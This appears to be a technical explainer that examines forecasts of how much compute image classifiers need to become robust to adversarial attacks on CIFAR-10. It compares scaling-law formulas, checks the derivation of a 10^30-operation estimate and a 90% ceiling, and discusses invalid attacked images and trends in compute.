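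The gap matters more because this recipe is among the most compute-intensive of the 320, which puts it at the top end of the range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows how an error in one data point affects a fitted line. An error in the middle of the range shifts the whole line slightly, while an error at either end tilts it, and a tilt has more effect the further the line is extended. Suppose the 19 points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and the top one is 63.58% instead of about 60%. The exponent then rises from 0.010 to nearly 0.014, and one unexplained failure to reproduce a result has lowered the compute multiple for going from 60% to 90% by more than four powers of ten, from 4 × 10^17 to about 10^13.

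### Choosing a formula

A pure power law cannot describe accuracy at every level of compute, because it has no upper limit and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Debenedetti and colleagues' formula reaches 100% at about 10^22 times the compute of a 60% model, and then keeps rising. The formula may still describe the range they measured, but a 90% target is far outside it.

One way to keep predicted accuracy below 100% is to apply the power law to the logarithm of accuracy. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fit −log(accuracy) = *A*/*C^k* to language models' results on ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy in this equation approaches 100% as compute, *C*, grows. They set no lower ceiling because they assume that a model with unlimited compute would get everything right. They also give a version with a ceiling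 for benchmarks that contain wrong or ambiguous labels. The assumption is riskier for attacked images because people misread some of them too.

Researchers can also apply the power law to the error rate and add a floor, which limits the maximum accuracy. Henighan and colleagues used this curve for loss.

The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose that a model has 60% robust accuracy and that ten times the compute raises this to 61.4%, as in Debenedetti and colleagues' fit. Four formulas that agree exactly on those two points give these multiples of the original compute:

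| Formula | To reach 70% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in accuracy | 5 million | 4 × 10^17 |
| Power law in the logarithm of accuracy | 60 million | 2 × 10^34 |
| Power law in the error rate, no floor | 120 million | 10^39 |
| Power law in the error rate, ceiling at 80% | 4 billion | Impossible |

The pure power law gives the most optimistic forecast of the four, even though the researchers who proposed it used it to argue that compute alone will not be enough.

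Data from real runs often cannot settle whether loss has a floor above zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 language models trained on computer code. One puts the lowest achievable loss at about 0.22 and the other at zero, yet both fit the data closely, with average errors of 1.03% and 0.82% respectively. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a mistake about the floor also distorts the estimated exponent.

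Even when researchers have settled on a formula, its constants may remain uncertain. Researchers usually fit them with software that starts from many guesses, adjusts each to reduce the mismatch with the data, and keeps the best. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied this method to four published sets of language-model runs, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The curves for each dataset then differed in the compute needed to reach the same loss, by a factor of 14 to 146 depending on the dataset.

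Part of that spread came from software that stopped before reaching the best fit, but better software does not remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but implied compute needs that differed 75-fold. They recommend reporting the range of predictions from all near-best fits.

### Curves that bend

All the formulas so far assume that one trend holds from the smallest run to the target. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, allow the trend to change, using a formula that astrophysicists already used for other data. With a single bend, the formula is

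$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}\,\bigl[\,1+(x/d)^{1/f}\,\bigr]^{c_1 f}}$$

Here *y* is a measure of performance such as the error rate, *x* is the quantity being scaled up, such as compute, and *a* is the limit that *y* approaches as *x* grows. Each further bend multiplies the denominator by another bracketed term with its own constants. With no bends, the formula is a power law plus the constant *a*.

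The curve bends at *x* = *d*. When *x* is far below *d*, the expression in square brackets is close to 1, so the part of *y* above the floor falls with exponent *c*₀. When *x* is far above *d*, the bracket adds *c*₁ to that exponent, making it *c*₀ + *c*₁. The curve gets steeper after the bend if *c*₁ is positive, and flattens or even turns upwards if *c*₁ is negative. The constant *f* sets how sudden the change is.

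Each bend adds three constants, so a formula with one bend already has six. With enough bends it could match any smooth curve, so a close fit is not evidence for the formula. Caballero and colleagues therefore judged it by how well it predicted results at larger scales. They compared it with four simpler formulas on 72 image-classification tasks and 20 language tasks. It was the most accurate on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best formula was the most accurate on 14% and 10%. To choose the number of bends, they suggest holding out the few largest-scale points available for fitting and seeing which number of bends predicts them best.

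One of their many examples uses adversarial robustness data from another group's ImageNet runs. The models trained against a 30-step PGD attack, and the curve describes their error rate under a 20-step one. It accurately predicted the results they had held out. However, *x* in this fit is the number of operations in one forward pass, which measures model size, not training compute. If every model saw the same images the same number of times, training compute would be roughly proportional to *x* and the curve would keep its shape. It would still describe only how the error rate changes when models grow and the data do not, so it cannot show how to reach a target with the least compute.

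The formula also cannot predict a sharp bend that lies well beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues showed this with small networks that learned to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. When they repeated the test on simulated data with no random variation, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, they still needed points from at least 415 examples, where the bend occurs.

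This limitation is serious for a curve as flat as the one for robust accuracy. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a flat stretch may mean either that the model is close to its limit or that it has not yet reached the point where rapid improvement begins. They trained a network on artificial curves to predict a range of likely continuations from the start of a real curve. But where the error was already falling, they never had the network predict across a later bend, because they considered such bends too hard to foresee. Its ranges therefore leave out the possibility that a steady trend will break.

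### Testing on larger runs

Researchers usually check a fitted curve against runs they left out of the fit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that choosing these runs at random mostly tests interpolation, because each one lies between runs used in the fit. A forecast needs to be tested on runs with more compute than any in the fit. Debenedetti and colleagues' recipe predictor passed a test on randomly held-out runs. The *R*² for their power law is even weaker evidence, because it measures agreement with the same 19 points they fitted.

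Krajewski and colleagues ran such a test on 12 language-model benchmarks. They fitted both their formula and a broken power law with one bend to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points for their formula and 2.5 for the broken power law, and each was more accurate on six benchmarks. Errors of this size are small for planning a language model, but for robust accuracy with an exponent of 0.01, a two-point error around 60% would change the estimated compute by a factor of nearly 30.

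A test from October 2026 favoured a different curve. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained world models for robots, which predict how a scene will change when the robot acts. They fitted four formulas to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and tested them on models with 4 billion and 8 billion. The winner was a "second-order" power law, whose exponent itself changes with compute:

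$$L = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

The other candidates were an ordinary power law with a floor, the broken power law with one bend, and a successor to it that Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* to handle several inputs at once, such as model size and amount of data. Their errors on the larger models, in thousandths of a unit of loss, were:

| Formula | Real robot | Simulated robot |
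|---|---|---|
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken power law | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Power law with a floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Unified law | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The choice of law also changed the estimate of the lowest achievable loss. For the simulated robot, the ordinary power law put it at 0.075 and the second-order law put it at 0.171, more than twice as high. Someone using the ordinary law would have expected much more room for improvement. The broken power law gave an estimate close to the second-order law's, which is some reason to trust the higher figure.

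The second-order law is still not a good general choice. When fitted to the real-robot data, it predicts that loss rises with compute below about 10^18 operations, which makes no sense as a description of training. The smallest run used 2 × 10^19 operations, so no run tested the formula in that range. A formula can predict somewhat larger models well and still be wrong further from the data it was fitted to.

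Longer extrapolations have sometimes worked. Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for small language models and correctly predicted how well GPT-4 would model computer code, at more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. However, they already knew GPT-4's result, and they tested the prediction on only one model and one measure. The estimate of 10^30 operations for CIFAR-10 extrapolates much further, to about 700 million times the compute of the record-holding model.

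## Where does the estimate of 10^30 operations come from?

The estimate comes from a formula that Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory fitted to about 100 of the more than 200 training runs in their study. The formula uses the size of the network and the number and quality of training images to predict the loss under attack, which a second formula converts to accuracy. With unlimited perfect images, predicted accuracy under PGD approaches a ceiling of about 90% as compute grows, and at 10^30 operations it is about one percentage point below that ceiling.

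### Why the training images are artificial

A network that keeps training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 real images eventually loses robustness. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured this with a mid-sized network, WideResNet-28-10. With only the real images, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 54.4% after 91 passes through the data and fell to 45.3% by the 400th. When they added a million generated images and kept the amount of training the same, accuracy reached 63.4% and stayed there.

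The extra images came from a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Accuracy was only about one point higher with 50 million generated images than with one million, but those runs processed only 20 million images in total (400 passes of 50,000 images each). Longer runs made better use of a large supply. With 20 million generated images, accuracy rose from 63.7% after 400 passes to 67.3% after 2,400.

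Better images helped even more. An earlier group had reached 66.11% with the larger WideResNet-70-16 and 100 million images from an older diffusion model. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with the same network, the same number of passes and half as many images from a newer diffusion model. People can hardly tell the two models' images apart, but the newer model has a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 1.82, compared with 3.28 for the older one. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and a perfect match scores 0.

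Wang and colleagues also varied quality directly by changing the number of denoising steps in the same diffusion model. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54 and a classifier with 57.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ten steps gave 2.48 and 62.8%, and twenty gave 1.82 and 63.4%. When they repeated one training run five times, the results varied by only about 0.12 points, so even the gain from ten to twenty steps is probably real.

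FID does not capture everything that matters, though. Images that the diffusion model generated without a specified class, and that were labeled afterwards, had an FID of 1.96 at best and gave 62.5%. That is slightly worse than the result from the ten-step images generated for a particular class, even though those have a higher FID. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the top models on the RobustBench leaderboard use generated images.

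### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues reused most of this recipe to train eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on images from seven sources. Four sources supplied 100 million images each, and they trained every network separately on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images from each source. The other three supplied 30 million each, for runs on 5, 10 and 30 million. These 232 runs and a few larger ones used more than 10^22 operations in total.

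The sources were Wang and colleagues' diffusion model, EDM, run at five different step counts, and two other generators, PFGM++ and discriminator guidance. The last column of the table shows how the formula behind the 10^30 estimate uses each source.

| Source of images | FID | Most images in one run | Use in the main formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator guidance, 20 steps | 1.65 | 100 million | Sets the basic constants |
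| PFGM++, 18 steps | 1.76 | 100 million | Held out as a test |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.82 | 100 million | Sets the effect of quality |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 30 million | Sets the effect of quality |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 100 million | Sets the effect of quality |
| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | 30 million | Held out as a test |
| EDM, 5 steps | 35.54 | 30 million | Left out |

Apart from rare repeats, each network saw each image only once, so the number of images in the formula refers to distinct images. None of these runs included real CIFAR-10 photographs. Before starting, the researchers searched for good learning rates and batch sizes at each amount of data, because a badly tuned large run would make scaling look less useful than it is.

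Every network was tested on the CIFAR-10 test set with a 40-step PGD attack, which takes much less compute than AutoAttack and gives accuracies about one percentage point higher. The fitted loss is the TRADES loss, which also counts errors on unaltered images.

### Three ways to fit the results

The simplest method uses only the lowest loss at each level of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues recorded the network size and number of images that produced each of these results, then fitted power laws to both. For the PFGM++ images, the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.56 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.43, so both should grow at similar rates. For the five-step EDM images, the powers are 0.73 and 0.27. Extra images help less when their quality is poor, so more of the compute should go to the network.

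This method needs a separate fit for each source of images. It cannot predict what a better generator would achieve, and it gives no estimate of the loss that remains with unlimited compute. The 10^30 estimate needs both, so it rests on a formula with separate terms for the network, the data and the floor:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

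*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of images, and the fitted constants are *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89 and *E* = 0.48. When FID is 0, both FID factors equal 1 and the formula reduces to one used in Chinchilla, an earlier study of language models.

Poor images raise the floor, which is the loss that remains however many images are added. The negative exponent on the data term makes that term smaller for worse images. This is consistent with the higher floor, because the data term covers only the loss that more images can remove, and that is a smaller share of the loss when the images are poor.

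Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula in two stages. They first found *A*, *B*, *E* and the exponents on *N* and *D* from the discriminator-guidance runs, which had the best images. They left out 12 of the 40 runs, those in which networks with fewer than 100 million parameters had trained on more than 10 million images, because small networks did worse in that range than the formula allows. Then, with those constants fixed, they found the two FID exponents from three of the EDM sources.

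The researchers' plots show that the formula predicted the losses well for both held-out sources. PFGM++, with an FID of 1.76, lies between two sources used in the fit. Six-step EDM is a harder test because its FID of 14.26 is about twice that of the worst source in the fit, but it tests extrapolation towards worse images. The forecast of 10^30 operations extrapolates towards better images, from an FID of 1.65 to 0, and no generator exists on which to test that.

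The formula fits poorly when the five-step images are included, so Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a more flexible one that covers all seven sources:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{2.7}\right)^{0.22}+E+0.04\,\log(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

Here *A* = 6.0, *B* = 7,000, *Q* = 0.007 and *E* = 0.52. As *D* grows, *B/D* shrinks until it is smaller than the FID term beside it, after which more images make little difference. With the published constants, that happens at a few hundred thousand images for the five-step source and at roughly a billion for discriminator guidance. This would explain why the simpler formula failed on the five-step images, since even the smallest run used 5 million of them, far past the point where more would help much.

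At an FID of 0, the two formulas have the same shape and similar constants, though the flexible one has a slightly higher floor. Bartoldson (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, released the code for all three fits.

### From loss to accuracy

Nobody sets a target in units of TRADES loss. To convert, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the discriminator-guidance runs:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

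The line fits those runs closely, with an *R*² of 0.98. At a loss of 0.48, the floor for perfect images, it gives 89.8% accuracy, the source of the 90% ceiling. The main formula gives a loss of about 0.73 for the largest run on these images, which corresponds to 71% accuracy. Any accuracy above 71% is an extrapolation beyond the results that support the line.

### Splitting a budget between network and images

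A training run on these networks takes about 7,822 operations per parameter per image, a figure that already includes the 27 passes in each adversarial training step. A budget of *C* operations therefore fixes the product *ND* at *M* = *C*/7822, and the remaining choice is how to divide it. Write *r* for 0.24 and *s* for 0.23. With perfect images, replacing *D* by *M/N* gives

$$L-E=\frac{A}{N^{r}}+\frac{B\,N^{s}}{M^{s}}$$

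A larger network shrinks the left-hand term, but it leaves fewer images within the budget, and the right-hand term grows. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when

$$\frac{rA}{N^{r}}=\frac{sB}{D^{s}}$$

At that point, making the network 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1% more images. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N^{*}=G\,M^{\,s/(r+s)},\qquad D^{*}=\frac{M^{\,r/(r+s)}}{G},\qquad G=\left(\frac{rA}{sB}\right)^{1/(r+s)}$$

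With the fitted values, *G* is about 0.477, and the exponents are 0.489 for network size and 0.511 for the number of images. With a hundred times the compute, both should therefore be about ten times larger.

Bartoldson and colleagues' rounded constants are enough to work out a compute budget by hand, though they do not print worked examples. For 10^21 operations, *M* is 1.28 × 10^17. The best network then has 0.477 × (1.28 × 10^17)^0.489 ≈ 110 million parameters and trains on about 1.1 billion images. The network term of the loss is 6.69/(1.12 × 10^8)^0.24 = 0.078, and the data term is 9.89/(1.14 × 10^9)^0.23 = 0.082. Adding the floor of 0.48 gives a loss of 0.640, which converts to an accuracy of 77.8%.

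For 10^30 operations, the same steps give 2.8 trillion parameters and 45 trillion images. The network and data terms have each shrunk to about 0.007, so the loss is 0.494 and the accuracy 88.7%. Two budgets in between show how the gains shrink:

| Operations | Parameters | Images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 110 million | 1.1 billion | 77.8% |
| 10^24 | 3.3 billion | 39 billion | 84.4% |
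| 10^27 | 97 billion | 1.3 trillion | 87.4% |
| 10^30 | 2.8 trillion | 45 trillion | 88.7% |

A thousandfold increase in compute adds 6.6 points at the start and 1.3 at the end. With the best split, everything above the floor shrinks as compute to the power −0.117, and the formula reduces to the simple scaling law with a floor:

$$L=0.48+\frac{46.8}{C^{\,0.117}}$$

Increasing compute tenfold removes about a quarter of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 365 times the compute. Accuracy is 12 points below its ceiling at 10^21 operations and one point below it at 10^30.

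All these accuracies are for the 40-step PGD test. The AutoAttack figures would be about a point lower, roughly 77% and 88% for the smallest and largest budgets. The paper cites the plotted curve for its 10^30 figure and describes the target only as human performance, which was about 90% in its own small study. With the rounded constants, the curve stays just below 90% at every budget, so 10^30 is better read as the point where the curve has nearly stopped rising.

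The largest run in the main fit used about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, so 10^30 is some four billion times more.

### What perfect images are worth

The calculation also assumes images that no generator can yet make. With real generators the ceiling is lower, because FID raises the floor. Putting each source's FID into the main formula gives these limits for unlimited compute:

| FID | Source | Ceiling under PGD |
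|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hypothetical | 89.8% |
| 1.65 | Discriminator guidance | 83.7% |
| 2.48 | EDM, 10 steps | 81.8% |
| 6.79 | EDM, 7 steps | 75.8% |
| 14.26 | EDM, 6 steps | 70.1% |

The estimates in the lower rows are rougher because the conversion from loss to accuracy comes only from runs on the best images, but the gap between the top two rows is large. If the formula is right, spending 10^30 operations on the best images in the study would give about 83% accuracy. No amount of compute would get past 84% with those images, so reaching 88% would require a better generator as well as the compute.

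Image quality also matters at ordinary budgets. At 10^21 operations, the formula gives 73.3% with discriminator-guidance images and 77.8% with perfect ones. With perfect images, a fifteenth of the compute would be enough for 73.3%. In its account of the work, LLNL (the Livermore laboratory) says that better images keep helping until they could pass for pictures from the real dataset.

### What the fits achieved in practice

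Bartoldson and colleagues used the fits to choose sizes for a new set of networks. The three methods give somewhat different best sizes, so the team picked sizes between the predictions of at least two of them. All three methods imply that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its data. It had 267 million parameters and trained on about 100 million images, counting repeats. For the same amount of training compute and the best available images, the main formula gives an optimum of about 93 million parameters and nearly three times as many images.

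Results from the new networks supported this advice. WideResNet-82-8, with 79 million parameters, used the same training compute as Wang and colleagues' network and scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more. It is less than a third of the size, so it needs less than a third of the compute to classify an image. Another run matched the earlier accuracy with 20% less training compute. The formula predicts about this saving, since training a network three times the best size to the same loss takes about 25% more compute.

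WideResNet-94-16, trained with a larger compute budget, reached 73.71% robust accuracy, which is still the highest in RobustBench's ranking. Its 500-million-image run had only 300 million different generated images to draw on, so it used many of them twice. It also included one real photograph for every seven generated images. Another network, trained only on generated images and using each one once, scored 71.7%.

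These runs provide a modest test of the formula beyond the data used to fit it. The record run used nearly six times the compute of the largest run in the fit. For its size, number of images and an FID of 1.65, the published constants give 73.6% under PGD, or about 72.6% under AutoAttack, and the actual result was about a point better. The formula is also too low by nearly one and a half points for WideResNet-82-8 and by a little over one point for Wang and colleagues' network. It may be too low for all three because they included real photographs, unlike the runs in the fit. An error of about a point at six times the compute is good, but it only weakly supports a forecast at four billion times the compute.

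A network slightly larger or smaller than the best size needs little extra training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size can reach the same loss with about 10% more compute by training on more images. The rounded constants give 14% more for that network, and about twice the compute for one a quarter of the best size. A smaller network can easily be worth the extra training if the classifier will process many images afterward.

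The constants describe WideResNets, and other types of network may do better with the same compute. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, on Wang and colleagues' images with nearly the same recipe. Their smaller version scored 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for WideResNet-70-16 after the same number of training passes, and each pass through the network took 44% fewer operations. A larger version scored 74.97% with five times as many training passes. They did not fit a scaling law, so it is unclear whether transformers only start out more accurate or also improve faster with compute.

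### How 10^30 operations become 3,000 years

Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that 10^30 operations would take 25,000 graphics processors, either NVIDIA's H100 or AMD's MI300, about 3,000 years. They assume the processors use TF32, a number format that gives up some precision for speed.

The H100 data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists 1,000 trillion TF32 operations per second for the faster version of the chip. The chip reaches that speed by skipping zeros in the network's weights, and is half as fast otherwise. AMD lists 490 trillion for the MI300A. At 490 trillion operations per second each, 25,000 chips perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or 3.9 × 10^26 per year, and would need about 2,600 years to perform 10^30. The published figure of 3,000 years is either rounded or allows for chips running at about 85% of their top speed. Chips in large training runs often run well below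 85%, so the real time would probably be longer.

Lower precision would shorten the 2,600 years. The H100 is twice as fast with 16-bit numbers and four times as fast with 8-bit ones, so training with 8-bit numbers would take about 650 years, if adversarial training still worked at that precision. For comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues apply the 6*ND* rule to Llama-7B, a 2023 language model with 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. That comes to 4 × 10^22 operations, which the same 25,000 chips could perform in about an hour.

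## How firm are the 10^30 estimate and the 90% ceiling?

The figure of 10^30 operations is very uncertain because it comes from an almost flat part of the curve, where a small change in the target or the fitted constants changes the answer by several powers of ten. The ceiling varies less, from 87% to 90% across different versions of the fit when the training images are assumed to be perfect. A small study with human raters suggests that the ceiling exists partly because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

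### How the answer depends on the target

Bartoldson and colleagues published their fitted constants but did not list the compute needed for different accuracy targets. The figures below are new calculations, from those constants, of the operations needed to reach each accuracy under 40-step PGD, assuming the best split between network size and number of images.

| Target | Main formula | Main formula, no runs left out | Flexible formula | Main formula, best generated images |
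|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^22 | 7 × 10^24 |
| 85% | 3 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^27 | Impossible |
| 88% | 10^28 | 6 × 10^29 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 89% | 10^31 | 10^44 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 89.5% | 10^35 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 90% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Ceiling | 89.8% | 89.0% | 86.8% | 83.7% |

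All the columns assume perfect images except the last, which uses the FID of the best images in the study.

For the main formula with perfect images, the compute needed to reach an accuracy *a* is roughly

$$C \approx \left(\frac{35.1}{0.8977-a}\right)^{8.51}$$

The denominator is the distance between the target and the ceiling, and the large exponent magnifies any change in it. Going from 80% to 80.5% closes a twentieth of that distance and takes 1.6 times the compute, while going from 89% to 89.5% closes nearly two thirds of it and takes almost 8,000 times the compute. A target of "about 89%" could therefore require anywhere from 2 × 10^29 operations (for 88.5%) to 10^35 (for 89.5%).

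Rounding alone changes the estimates considerably. The published floor under the loss, 0.48, could be rounded from any value between 0.475 and 0.485. Across that range, with the other constants unchanged, the compute needed to reach 88% varies from about 2 × 10^27 to 9 × 10^28 operations. With a floor of 0.475, reaching 90% also becomes possible, but it would take more than 10^37 operations.

### How the ceiling depends on the fit

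The second column of figures gives the results when the fit includes the 12 runs that Bartoldson and colleagues left out, which trained small networks on many images. They report that the constants hardly change, and the floor indeed rises only from 0.48 to 0.49, but that multiplies the compute needed to reach 88% by about 50.

The flexible formula, which covers all seven sources of images, has a floor of 0.52 and never reaches 88%. Its ceiling is fairly close to the main formula's for perfect images, which nobody has, but lower for the generated images that existed at the time. In the main formula, poor images only raise the floor. The flexible formula also has a term for the images' flaws that no amount of extra data removes. For the best images in the study, this term lowers the ceiling to about 79%, compared with 84% in the main formula.

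A third fit, a power law through the lowest loss at each level of compute, has no ceiling. For the PFGM++ images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, which converts to about 88% accuracy, while the other two formulas predict 80% and 79%. Bartoldson and colleagues say that all three approaches suggest similar conclusions. The approaches do give similar advice on how large a network to train, but a gap of eight points at 10^25 operations is a serious disagreement about the value of compute. The power law is probably too optimistic, since a straight line cannot show a bend that lies beyond the data. But the training runs in the fit cover only about three powers of ten in compute, and nobody has trained a network large enough to show which curve is right.

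Converting loss to accuracy adds another uncertainty, because loss depends on how confident a network is as well as on whether it is right. Suppose that on every image a network gives the correct class a probability of 62%, a typical level of confidence for a robust network, and that its output never changes under attack. It would classify every image correctly, but its TRADES loss would be 0.48, the same as the fitted floor.

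A floor under the loss therefore does not imply that the network must make mistakes. The 90% figure also requires the straight-line relationship between loss and accuracy to continue from 71%, the highest accuracy in the runs behind it, up to the ceiling. The line cannot continue all the way to zero loss, where it would give an accuracy of 126%. If it bends before the loss reaches its floor, the true ceiling is above or below 90%, depending on whether it bends upwards or downwards.

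### Images that fool people too

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the ceiling came from a flaw in their formulas or from the test itself. If an attack within the permitted limits turns a picture of a horse into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" labels the image correctly but is marked wrong. The researchers call such pictures invalid, and a benchmark that contains them has a maximum score below 100%.

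The record-setting network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team each labelled all 2,629 attacked images with one of the ten classes and marked their confidence in each label as low or high. GPT-4 rated the same images in the same way. The three people then labelled the original versions.

The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 about 44%. Every person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the originals. To get a score for the whole test set, the researchers assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly. That gives an average accuracy of 90.46% for people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

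An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule is meant to exclude lucky guesses. It left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, because the attack had added features of another animal or object. The rest showed no clear object of any class.

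Removing the invalid images raises both scores:

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network's score rises by almost six points, and Bartoldson and colleagues describe this as a more optimistic view of progress. But the human score rises by about the same amount, so the network is still 17 points behind. Invalid images help to explain why nobody can score 100%, but not why the best network scores so much lower than people.

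### Is the ceiling a human limit?

The human estimate of 90.46% is close to the fitted ceiling of 89.8%, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each as support for the other. The match is suggestive because the two numbers come from quite different kinds of evidence, but there are several reasons not to give it too much weight.

The fitted ceiling could easily have been different from 90%, and with the flexible formula it is 87%. It is also a ceiling on accuracy against PGD, while the human figure is for AutoAttack. Against AutoAttack, the ceiling would be about a percentage point lower.

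The human figure is also rough. It gives people full credit for 7,371 attacked images that they never saw, which can only raise it. But the 2,629 images they did see seem to have been hard even before the attack. Judging from the reported drop in accuracy, the raters must have misread roughly one in eight of the originals, so perhaps a third of their errors on the attacked versions come from small, unclear photographs rather than from the attack. There were only three raters, all from the team running the study, so it is hard to say how much other people's scores would differ. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add to the data.

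The share of invalid images also doesn't closely match the ceiling. A network that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.7%, about three points above the fitted ceiling, so something else must account for the remaining errors.

A deeper problem, which the researchers point out, is that AutoAttack targeted the network, so their figures do not show how people would do against an attack aimed at them. Such an attack might find changes that mislead people on many of the 7,371 images that the network got right, in which case the human limit is below 90%. The number of invalid images also depends on which network is attacked. An ordinary network fails after changes that people hardly notice, so the attack need not alter what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), who found that people are easier to fool with images made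 by attacking a robust network. Attacks may therefore produce more invalid images as networks become more robust.

Salvatore and colleagues, by contrast, write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, or at least that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. The 727 invalid images are clear exceptions to the second claim. But Salvatore and colleagues' main finding is evidence against assuming that a network that reached the ceiling would see as people do. A network could match the human score on this test and still confidently label random-looking noise as a cat, because the test only includes images close to real photographs.

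Part of the ceiling may come from the training recipe, which people could change. In one example from the study, the ten-step PGD attack used in training altered an image of a horse so that raters could take it for either a horse or a dog. The network would still have to learn to label it a horse. If many training images are like this, the network is learning from wrong labels, and removing those images might raise the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

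They also propose two changes to the benchmark. The simpler one is to have people identify the invalid images and leave them out, as in the table above. The more ambitious one is to replace the limit on pixel changes with a threat model that permits only changes that preserve what the picture shows. This would define the problem better, but it is much harder to specify, because a program can check whether a pixel has changed by more than 8/255 more easily than it can check whether a picture still shows a horse. Either change would require a new scaling law, because the constants behind the 10^30 figure describe losses on the full test set, including invalid images, and can't be used to estimate how much compute it would take to reach 96% on the valid ones.

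### How far away is 10^30?

The largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. That is a two-thousandth of 10^30. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

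For CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with as much compute as Grok 4, the main formula predicts about 87% accuracy under PGD with perfect images and 81–82% with the best images in the study. A very large training run in 2026 would therefore achieve most of the improvement that the formula allows, and the remaining 2,000-fold increase in compute to 10^30 FLOP would add only one or two points.

Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of 3,000 years assumes 25,000 chips. The largest known AI data centre now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Running at top speed in the same number format, that many H100s would need about 43 years. Meta is building a data centre that should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would cut the time to about 17 years.

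Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a run started later on better chips would overtake them. Finishing 10^30 operations in nine months would take nearly 60 data centres the size of today's largest.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow from 5 × 10^26 to 10^30 in a little under five years, and runs of that size would become normal. It would take about five and a half years if compute grew fourfold a year and four and a quarter if it grew sixfold, the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval.

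Growth may slow before then. About a third of it has come from longer training runs, which have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach the nine-month limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and developers did not make up for it with more chips, the same growth would take about six years. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. Companies have paid for it because larger language models are worth more to them, but probably no one would spend as much on a model that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes.

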